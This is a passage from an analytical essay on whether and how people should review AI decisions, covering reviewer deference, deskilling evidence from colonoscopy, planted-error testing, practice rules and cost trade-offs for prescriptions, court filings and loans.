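Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had a second scan within 30 days, which gives a partial check on the first. Judging by the percentages, a radiologist had rejected the AI's flag on the first scan for only about 26 of them. In about 17 of these cases, the AI and the radiologist agreed that the second scan showed no clot, and in about eight they agreed that it showed one. The AI may have been right the first time in some of those eight, but a clot could also have formed between the scans.

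The same problem affects cases in which the radiologist diagnosed a clot and the AI did not. About 48 of these patients had a second scan, and in 54% of them the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on it. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on the second only 36% of the time, so a clear second scan is weak evidence against the first diagnosis.

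The follow-up scans supported the AI in some disagreements and the radiologist in others. They cannot establish who was right at the time, and patients who return for another scan are unlikely to be typical. To tell learning from deference, independent experts would need to reread a random sample of flagged scans from the first year and from later years, without seeing the AI's answer. If radiologists had learned, they would be rejecting fewer correct flags but just as many false ones. If they had become deferential, they would be accepting more false flags.

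### When the reviewer and the AI share evidence

A person working with an AI often does no better than the AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. People and AI did better together when the person was more accurate than the AI.

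*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the doctors using it did not clearly beat the AI alone.

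Amin and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging clues from a common pool. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence and so counts the shared clues twice, a mistake called correlation neglect. For example, a doctor who sees a worrying test result might feel more certain because the AI also flags a problem, even though the AI relied on the same test.

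The model measures the strength of a source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Let P be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, H the person's, M the AI's, and v the overlap. The average squared errors are:

- Person alone: 1 ÷ (P + H)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (P + M)
- Person with AI: 1 ÷ (P + H + M) + 2vM ÷ (P + H + M)²

The last term is the penalty for overlap. The table shows what happens as the AI improves, assuming P and H are both 1 and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's clues. Lower numbers are better.

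| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double counting | Person with AI, no double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The weakest AI slightly increases the person's error, because its few new clues do not make up for the double counting. At a precision of 1, the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. Once the AI's precision passes about 1.1, adding the person makes the result worse, and at 1.4 it raises the error from 0.42 to 0.46. The combination would never be the best choice if the overlap were above three-quarters, while even a weak AI would help the person if the overlap were below half.

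The harm comes entirely from how the person uses the advice. Someone who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than they or the AI would alone. But with the strongest AI in the table, even this ideal person improves on the AI alone by only 0.002, which would rarely justify paying for a review.

Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than with a person, but this assumes that people never learn to use it better. In the model, the person blends two estimates, whereas someone reviewing a prescription approves or refuses it. People can also make the opposite mistake and give AI predictions too little weight, as the radiologists did. It is still sensible to conclude from the model that reviewers are most useful when they have evidence the AI has not seen, and that interfaces should make clear which evidence the AI has already used.

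Some people may be better at reviewing AI output than others. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data on 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Their average accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy tended to gain more, possibly because they were better at judging when to defer to the AI.

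### Measuring a reviewer

Speed, confidence and signs of activity are poor measures of how well someone reviews. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people checking an AI agent's work find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. In the lung-clot study, radiologists who moved their cursor over the AI's highlighted image for about a quarter of its flags agreed with the AI 91% of the time. Agreement was about 81% both for those who did this least and for those who did it most, perhaps for different reasons.

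An organisation could estimate a reviewer's detection rate directly by planting known errors among their ordinary cases and counting how many the reviewer corrects, as long as it removes any missed errors before they affect anyone. Airport security systems already do this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then telling the screener that the image was a test. A precise estimate needs a fair number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50–70%.

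Planted errors also change how people work. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when 50 trials with known answers and feedback were added, whether all or only half of the added trials contained a T. A later experiment suggested this happened because targets seemed more common. An organisation that plants errors may therefore improve its reviewers' work, but will overestimate how well they would do without planted errors.

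The planted errors have to resemble real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the test trials. The size of the errors matters too, since experts in *EduPanel* detected 29% of errors that were two points from the right rating and 55% of those four points away. A hospital that plants only tenfold overdoses will learn little about whether its doctors notice a missing blood test. Planted errors also cannot measure how often reviewers lack the information needed to spot a real one.

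Comparing reviewers' judgements before and after they see the AI's answer shows what the AI changed. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians adopted the answer of an AI system, CORA, in 64.3% of cases where they were initially wrong and it was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of cases where they were initially right and it was wrong. An organisation needs both figures, because a reviewer who never changes an answer would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. It can calculate them only for cases where it knows the right answer. Asking for a first judgement may itself make reviewers less willing to change their answers, so an organisation that normally shows the AI's answer first should treat the results as approximate.

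An organisation can also compare how often reviewers override the AI with how often the AI is wrong. For example, radiologists might go from rejecting 30% of the AI's lung-clot flags to rejecting 12%. If independent experts found that 10% of the flags were false, at least two-thirds of the earlier rejections were mistakes, so the fall could be an improvement. If 25% were false, radiologists who rejected 12% accepted at least 13 of every 25 false flags. Matching rates would be little evidence that radiologists caught the AI's errors, because they might have rejected the wrong flags.

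## Keeping reviewers able to check without the machine

A reviewer who catches most planted errors this year may catch fewer in three years if an AI does most of the work in between. An organisation's skill at checking grows with practice and training and shrinks with disuse and retirement. Doctors who read scans and lawyers who research precedents get this practice by doing their jobs, so an organisation that gives the work to an AI also ends the practice, often without meaning to.

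Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system does alone, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper, and some of its evidence, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays, is only distantly related to reviewing prescriptions.

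Older research on unused skills is more solid. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a review which found that unused skills fade faster in cognitive tasks than in physical ones, and a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. Years of experience may therefore be a poor guide to how well a reviewer can currently work unaided.

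### Evidence from colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using an AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from AI-off days in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

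In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. On days when the doctors used AI, the rate was 25.3%. AI seemed to add about three points compared with days without it in the same months, but doctors using it did no better than they had before it was introduced. If exposure to AI lowers doctors' unaided performance, trials that compare AI-assisted with unassisted colonoscopies may exaggerate its benefit.

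A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed from earlier ones. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

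Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience and were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue against a general time trend because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, but the same reasoning makes a rapid loss of skill unlikely. Less careful inspection seems a better explanation, though the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

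Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a reply with the same title, suggest that doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure those tasks, so it cannot test the idea. In their published answer, three of the original researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating".

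Later results are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
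|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Among the less experienced doctors, the apparent gain almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The result for experienced doctors does not rule out harm, since its confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%.

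Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would help a hospital that gives up its AI, but a hospital whose AI breaks down for a day is in a situation more like that of the Polish doctors.

Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre that had installed AI in half of its rooms. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years, although ordinary learning during that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

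Together, these studies make a lasting loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested. However, all the doctors still carried out the whole procedure themselves, so the studies are weak evidence about jobs in which an AI makes the decision and a person only approves it.

### How a better checker can weaken the reserve

Gan and Gan model an organisation that checks work with both people and an automated checker, and decides how much human practice to pay for. They measure the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones with a standard index from signal detection theory:

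d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. If the sources of evidence are independent, their contributions to the square of the index add up:

d′² = baseline + human skill + automated checker

People without specific training contribute the baseline, which is 0.25 in the illustration. The false-alarm rate is 5%. The organisation chooses the level of practice and training that minimises its total costs, including the harm from missed errors. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

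| Automated checker | Its contribution to d′² | Human skill kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These are outputs of a model with assumed costs and rates of forgetting. Nobody has measured them in a real workplace.

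The formula shows why the organisation lets skill decline. With the weak checker working, raising human skill from 0.48 to 5.12 would increase detection from 53% to 87%. With the strong checker, the same increase in skill would raise detection only from 99.3% to 99.9%, so practising to maintain skill would rarely be worthwhile.

The organisation isn't being careless, because it bears all the harm from missed errors in this illustration and does better on average with the strong checker. Over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one. During checker failures, however, it misses 41.3% with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one. An organisation that bears less of the harm keeps even less skill. With the medium checker, one that bears 30% of the harm would catch only 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one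 that bears all of it.

Retraining reviewers after a failure does not protect the decisions made before the training takes effect. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay at or above a required skill level of 1 until then, they need to start at about 1.37 (1 ÷ 0.9³).

The organisation could instead pay to maintain a minimum level of skill at all times. Keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any failure would add about 15% to its costs with the strong checker. It could also accept more false alarms during a failure. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% would increase initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6%, but would also delay more good outputs. Sometimes the organisation can wait. A clinic can often postpone a routine renewal for a day, but a hospital can't postpone reading a scan for a suspected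 lung clot.

The model covers only failures that the organisation knows about. An AI that fails to recognise a new kind of case may keep giving confident answers, and nobody will call in the reserve. The result also depends on human skill and the checking tool being substitutes. If the tool produces evidence that only an expert can interpret, a better tool could make expertise more valuable. Gan and Gan propose testing the mechanism by giving teams a checking tool in random order and repeatedly measuring how well they detect errors without it.

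### Training the next reviewers

Experienced reviewers eventually retire, and their replacements usually learn by doing the routine work that AI now takes over. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the "Missing Junior Loop". Their equation for the growth of expertise, with some letters changed, is:

growth of S = δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1 − γ) − λS

S is the stock of expertise, E is time in formal education, W is time on routine work, and P is time on simulated practice. σ is the fidelity of the simulation, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as real work). γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, δ sets the overall speed of learning, and λ is the rate at which expertise is lost.

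Because the equation multiplies education by practice, more lectures cannot make up for having no practice. Suppose γ is 0.3 and a law firm automates 90% of its junior lawyers' routine research. The flow of new expertise would fall to about 20% of its former level (0.1 to the power of 0.7). If the juniors spent the freed time on simulations half as instructive as real work, the flow would recover to about 66%.

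The firm might not notice for years. Suppose it lost 5% of its expertise a year and had previously replaced all of it. After ten years without simulations, it would still have about 69% of its original expertise, but it would then need years to train replacements.

The equation probably exaggerates the loss of expertise, because it leaves out any expertise people gain by checking AI output. A junior lawyer who checks AI research and is told which mistakes a senior colleague found would presumably learn something. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to make simulated practice much better and cheaper. But they argue that experts' corrections become training data, so reviewing today's AI helps automate more of the reviewers' own work.

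Direct evidence from law, medicine and finance is thin. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. This finding fits the first step of the argument, but it doesn't establish that law firms, hospitals or banks are producing fewer capable reviewers.

In medicine, the concern is more about how trainees learn. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that people who learn ultrasound only with AI may never learn to recognise its mistakes, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did not get worse after using AI, but they had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so the result is weak evidence about people who have never worked without AI.

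### Minimum-practice rules

Some industries already require people to keep in practice. *Conditions of licenses*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), requires nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before they return to duty. Operators also take an annual operating test, and Gan and Gan note that they practise specified emergencies every year, on a simulator where necessary.

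eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, which they can do in an approved simulator. A pilot who lapses must make three more while a check pilot supervises, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine.

The pilots' rule does not specify how much of this flying they must do by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, Gan and Gan report, a government auditor found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight and could not easily find out how often they practised it. A rule for reviewers of AI decisions would need to count unaided work separately, because reviewers could meet a general requirement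 by approving AI output without preserving their skill.

For radiologists, the rule would have to specify the condition they must be able to find as well as the number of scans they read. In the lung-clot study, a radiologist with a typical workload saw only about seven AI flags a year, so reading a few dozen ordinary scans unaided would give little practice at finding clots. Hospitals could add old scans with settled diagnoses. They could also have radiologists record a finding on new scans before seeing the AI's result, which would give them practice without denying patients the AI's help.

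The rule would also need a test with pass marks for both missed clots and false alarms, because a radiologist who flagged every scan would miss nothing. By Gan and Gan's calculations, a test with 100 abnormal and 100 normal cases could distinguish someone who catches half of the errors from someone who catches 90%. It could not reliably detect the skill lost in one period without practice, which is about 15% in their illustration. To notice a gradual decline, a hospital would need to combine results across radiologists or over several years. The test should also include unfamiliar cases, since people may have to handle those when an AI fails.

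A rule for credit officers is harder to write because officers who practise on past loans do not find out which refused applicants would have repaid. Unless the bank has approved some loans at random, the rule could cover only errors that the bank can confirm from the file, such as a misread income or a debt counted twice. Passing a test on those errors would not show that an officer can predict who will repay.

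Both existing rules also depend on someone qualified to supervise people who have lapsed. A bank would therefore need to keep at least a few credit officers in practice at all times, because if they all lapsed at once, it would have nobody to retrain them.

In the earlier cost example, an organisation that reviews all its AI's decisions could set aside 5% of cases for professionals to decide unaided. This would add about $2.80 to its average cost per decision and $5.25 to society's, because a professional alone makes more mistakes than an AI and a reviewer working together. If the professionals practised on the same number of old cases instead, at $60 each, this would add $3 per decision for both the organisation and society. The organisation would save slightly by using live cases, but old cases would cost society less and would also let the organisation measure how many errors its reviewers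 can catch.

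## Arguments for and against keeping a person in each decision

Paying reviewers and maintaining their skills makes sense only if they achieve something that cheaper arrangements would not. An organisation could instead audit a sample of decisions, let people appeal to a human, or hold a named executive accountable for the system. Several common arguments for human review support one of these alternatives better than they support having a person examine every output before it takes effect.

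### Information the system lacks

The most practical argument for review is about information:

1. A reviewer knows, or can find out, something relevant that the system does not.
2. Sometimes this information shows that the output is wrong.
3. The reviewer will notice the mistake and correct it.
4. So review prevents errors.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer-advocacy group, backed the Utah medical board's call to suspend AI prescription renewals. It says a clinician may need to consider a change in the patient's condition, an overdue blood test, a side effect, or an interaction with a new drug. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that some decisions require people to apply vague or conflicting goals to circumstances nobody foresaw, and that fixed rules work badly in these cases. This applies more to the risk scores Green studied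 than to current language models, which can read a letter explaining unusual circumstances.

One argument against keeping a person in each decision is that the reviewer may be less accurate than the system. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that imitates a panel of doctors. It chooses questions and tests step by step, updating its diagnosis as it goes (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Physicians reached it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

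Suppose a doctor from this study reviewed the AI's diagnoses and overruled it whenever they disagreed. If the two made unrelated mistakes, then in 100 hard cases the doctor would correct about six of the AI's errors but replace about 53 correct diagnoses with wrong ones.

However, the cases were simulated, the doctors were generalists working alone, and the study did not measure patient outcomes. The doctors also could not examine a patient or draw on previous contact with one, so the study did not test the advantage that the argument for review depends on. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess the same patients independently.

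Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors when researchers tested it on real past cases, including some from a Boston emergency department. The AI's advantage is therefore probably not just a product of simulations. But hospital staff had already seen these patients, so the study does not show that an AI could do without the information the staff gathered.

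A person who is less accurate than the system can still be a useful reviewer if they overrule it only with good reason. Review makes decisions more accurate when reviewers fix more errors than they introduce. The physicians in the earlier dermatology study introduced more than they fixed. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants before trial, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. The racial difference is more worrying than the additional detention, which doesn't prove that the judges were wrong because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done.

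Often an organisation can also give the missing information to the system. If an AI renews prescriptions without seeing kidney tests, connecting it to patients' records would help with every renewal, whereas a reviewer has to look up each test separately. Green similarly recommends that an agency change an algorithm that ignores an essential factor, or stop using it. The argument for review is strongest when the information comes from an examination or a conversation and nobody has recorded it.

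### A safeguard against repeated errors and change

Reviewers might also protect against failures of the system as a whole:

1. Professionals make different mistakes from one another, but a model can make the same mistake in every similar case.
2. People who see every output will notice the mistake before it does much harm.
3. So a person should see every output.

Suppose 500 doctors renew 100,000 prescriptions a year, and a newly discovered drug interaction makes 1,000 of those renewals dangerous. If a tenth of the doctors haven't heard of the interaction, they will approve about 100 dangerous renewals. If an AI does all the renewals and has a 10% chance of not knowing about the interaction, the average is also 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

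Reviewing every decision is not necessarily the best protection. Suppose the same 500 doctors review the AI's renewals and catch 60% of the dangerous ones. Each doctor sees about two dangerous renewals a year, catches about one, and may take it for an isolated error. Unless someone collects the doctors' corrections and uses them to fix the system, about 400 dangerous renewals will get through each year.

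An auditor who rechecks a random 5% of renewals, and also catches 60% of the dangerous ones in that sample, has a 3% chance of detecting any given dangerous renewal. On average, the auditor will find the first after about 33 dangerous renewals, or 12 days. If the company then repairs the system, the harm stops. At $20 per check, the audit costs $100,000 a year and full review costs $2 million. If reviewers reported their corrections centrally, full review would reveal the problem sooner, after about two dangerous renewals, which could justify the higher cost for a drug that can kill.

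A similar argument for having a person examine each output is that systems are tested on past cases. Laws, drugs and economies change, and a system may keep applying what used to be true. A reviewer who keeps up with the field may notice. But if a court overturns a precedent or a regulator recalls a drug, one person who follows the news can pause the system for everyone. Slower changes are harder to spot in individual cases, and an organisation is more likely to find them by auditing random samples and comparing the results over time.

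Relying on human reviewers can also give false assurance. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies assume, and that the policies therefore make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems.

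Suppose a hospital's doctors are wrong in 3% of decisions and an AI is wrong in 6%. If managers believe that reviewers will catch 60% of the AI's errors, they will expect an error rate of 2.4% and adopt the AI. If reviewers actually catch only 30%, the rate will be 4.2%, and patients will face more errors than before.

Green sees the same faith in human discretion in *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in that case that judges could consult COMPAS, a program that estimates defendants' risk of rearrest, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it can never change a sentence, and that if it can, the court still has to decide whether it is accurate and fair enough to do so.

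*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares loose use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. In a robot's control loop, a person receives information and sends back instructions that change what the robot does, but someone kept "in the loop" by a colleague usually just receives information. A company can therefore use the phrase to suggest that its reviewers have control when they have very little. Some legal protections apply only to decisions made without human involvement, which gives companies another reason to describe a person as involved. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it.

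These criticisms are persuasive about review that nobody has tested, but they don't show that review is useless. A reviewer who misses 40% of errors is unreliable but can still catch enough to justify the cost of review. Green doesn't propose simply removing people either, but would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively, and then to get public approval. This standard is sensible for decisions with a known right answer, but it is much harder to meet for loan refusals, where an experiment usually cannot establish whether the reviewer was right.

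### Someone to answer for the result

Another argument for review would apply even if the AI were more accurate than any professional:

1. People are owed reasons for serious decisions, and someone must answer when those decisions are wrong.
2. Software cannot answer for anything.
3. So a person must approve each decision.

The second premise is true under current law. Public Citizen points out that no software holds a medical licence or takes on a doctor's ethical duties. An American court cannot make an AI system compensate a patient.

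Accountability doesn't require a person in each decision, because someone can answer for a decision without having reviewed it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses teams of people and robots in disaster response, sets two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to relevant facts and human reasons ("tracking"), and a responsible person or institution must understand the system ("tracing"). A bank could meet the second condition by giving responsibility for its credit model to an executive who understands it.

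An executive responsible for 100,000 decisions cannot explain any particular one, which is an argument for having a person review each decision. But a reviewer who approves a credit score without knowing how the model produced it can only guess at the reason for the score. To give their own reasons, reviewers have to reach their own judgement, which may take nearly as long as making the decision from scratch.

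Putting a person in each decision can also direct blame at someone who could have done little to prevent the mistake. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Here, though, the person operating the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off backup pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored repeated problems with clogged filters. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident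 worse, but argues that the focus on them hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the woman. Green describes a similar reaction in Detroit after police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, but had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

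One experiment gives some reason to doubt that, when an AI is involved in harm, all the blame would go to the company that deployed it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in written cases, such as a scam that used a cloned voice. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim, depending on how the researchers measured it. That range is too wide to show how common the problem is, and the users in these cases were not professional reviewers.

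Reviewers can still deserve blame. A doctor who has the patient's records, enough time and the power to refuse a renewal can fairly be held responsible for approving it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, recommend designing oversight so that people know enough and have enough influence over the outcome to be morally responsible. Public Citizen wants records of what the AI relied on, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* adds that logs should record what the reviewer could see at the time. Such records would help investigators tell a careless reviewer from one who had no way to find the mistake.

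### A chance to contest the decision

One argument for keeping a person in each decision is that those affected can sometimes spot mistakes, but can get them corrected only if someone with authority listens. A loan applicant, for example, may know that the bank has misread their income.

The need to give people a chance to object is a good argument for appeals, but a poor one for reviewing every output in advance. A loan officer who approves the AI's refusal without speaking to the applicant gives them no such chance. An appeal gives them one if they receive the reasons for the refusal and the person hearing the appeal can change the result. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which an organisation explains its decisions but offers no reviewer or remedy. European data-protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

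Green objects that relying on appeals leaves the work to people who have already been harmed. Many won't know they can appeal or won't have the means, and the remedy may come too late. For the same reason, health insurers can save money on wrong denials when few patients challenge them. An organisation can make appeals easier and audit uncontested decisions, but neither helps much if the harm is immediate. An appeal cannot give back the time a man loses to a wrongful arrest, so the argument for review before the decision takes effect is much stronger in such cases.

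### The risk of losing review for good

An organisation that stops reviewing AI decisions may find it hard to start again. By then, its professionals may have lost their skills or left, and its customers may expect instant answers. Public Citizen fears that pilots like Utah's will make it normal for AI to do core medical work before safeguards exist. If unnecessary review wastes some money but dropping review too early does lasting damage, an organisation should keep it until there is good evidence that stopping is safe.

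This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it includes no standard for when the evidence is good enough, so it could justify review indefinitely. A requirement for review can also be hard to reverse, because professionals who earn money from it will have a reason to defend it.

Measures cheaper than reviewing every decision can also preserve the option of returning to human decisions. In the base example, an organisation with no review could have professionals decide 5% of cases unaided, at an extra cost of about $3.30 per decision. Reviewing everything would cost it a net $11 more. A government can grant permission for a limited period, as Utah did with Doctronic, so that automation ends unless officials renew the permission. These measures would keep some expertise and legal control, although 5% of the work would not support enough professionals to take over all the work at once.

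### When the alternative is no expert

Some people cannot afford an expert, so a rule requiring expert review may leave them with no help at all. Advocates of review usually leave out this possibility, comparing only an AI working alone with an AI that an expert checks.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) gives the example of Joe, whose airline refuses to refund a $50 ticket. A lawyer would cost $500, so Joe has little reason to sue. The airline already employs a lawyer who handles each extra case for $10. If Joe can also get AI advice for $10, suing may become worthwhile, even if the advice is sometimes wrong.

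Suppose Joe would have a 70% chance of winning a $50 claim. The claim is worth $35 on average, so Joe gains $25 after paying $10 for the AI. If a rule required a lawyer to check the claim for $30, Joe would lose $5 on average and would do better to drop it. Amir and colleagues note that courts have punished people without lawyers for AI errors they lacked the expertise to recognise. A 2.5% chance of a $1,000 penalty would cancel Joe's $25 gain, and he may not know about the risk.

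The same can apply to prescriptions. In the base numbers, reviewing 1,000 AI renewals costs $20,000 and prevents 12 errors, which would have done $36,000 of harm. Suppose going without a renewal does a patient $1,000 of harm on average. If the extra cost or delay of review led more than about 17 of the 1,000 patients to go without, requiring review would do more harm than good.

This objection applies only to people who would otherwise have had no expert. A hospital that replaces its doctors with an AI cannot defend the change by saying the AI is better than nothing. Wrong advice can also badly harm people who have no other help. Amir and colleagues point out that individual users, who are often vulnerable, bear the losses from the AI's mistakes, and that good results for most users can hide those losses. They propose insurance to compensate users, instead of compulsory review by a lawyer.

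### A prescription renewal, a court filing and a loan refusal

The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each argument applies to three decisions, and lists alternatives to reviewing every output that might satisfy it.

| Argument for review | Prescription renewal | Court filing | Loan refusal | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Strong if the reviewer sees records or the patient, otherwise weak | Strong | Weak | Better data for the AI |
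| Repeated errors | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Random audits and the power to stop the system |
| Changing conditions | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Monitoring and automatic updates |
| Someone to answer | Moderate | Strong | Strong | A named responsible person |
| Chance to contest | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Appeals |
| Hard to reverse | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Unaided practice and time limits |

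The cost of review matters as well. If a reviewer spoils no good outputs, review is worthwhile for society when the share of errors it catches exceeds:

cost of review ÷ (error rate × harm per error)

On the base numbers, a doctor reviewing prescription renewals must catch at least 33% of the AI's errors for the review to be worth its cost ($20 ÷ (2% × $3,000)). A doctor who reads only the answers the patient gave the AI may well catch fewer, while one who can see recent test results has a better chance of reaching 33%. Appeals are a poor substitute for review, because a patient who gets the tablets they asked for has no reason to complain. A clinic could reasonably rely on audits and automatic checks of the patient's records for hay fever tablets. But a mistake with a blood thinner could do serious harm before an audit found it, so there is a good case for reviewing every renewal of that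 drug.

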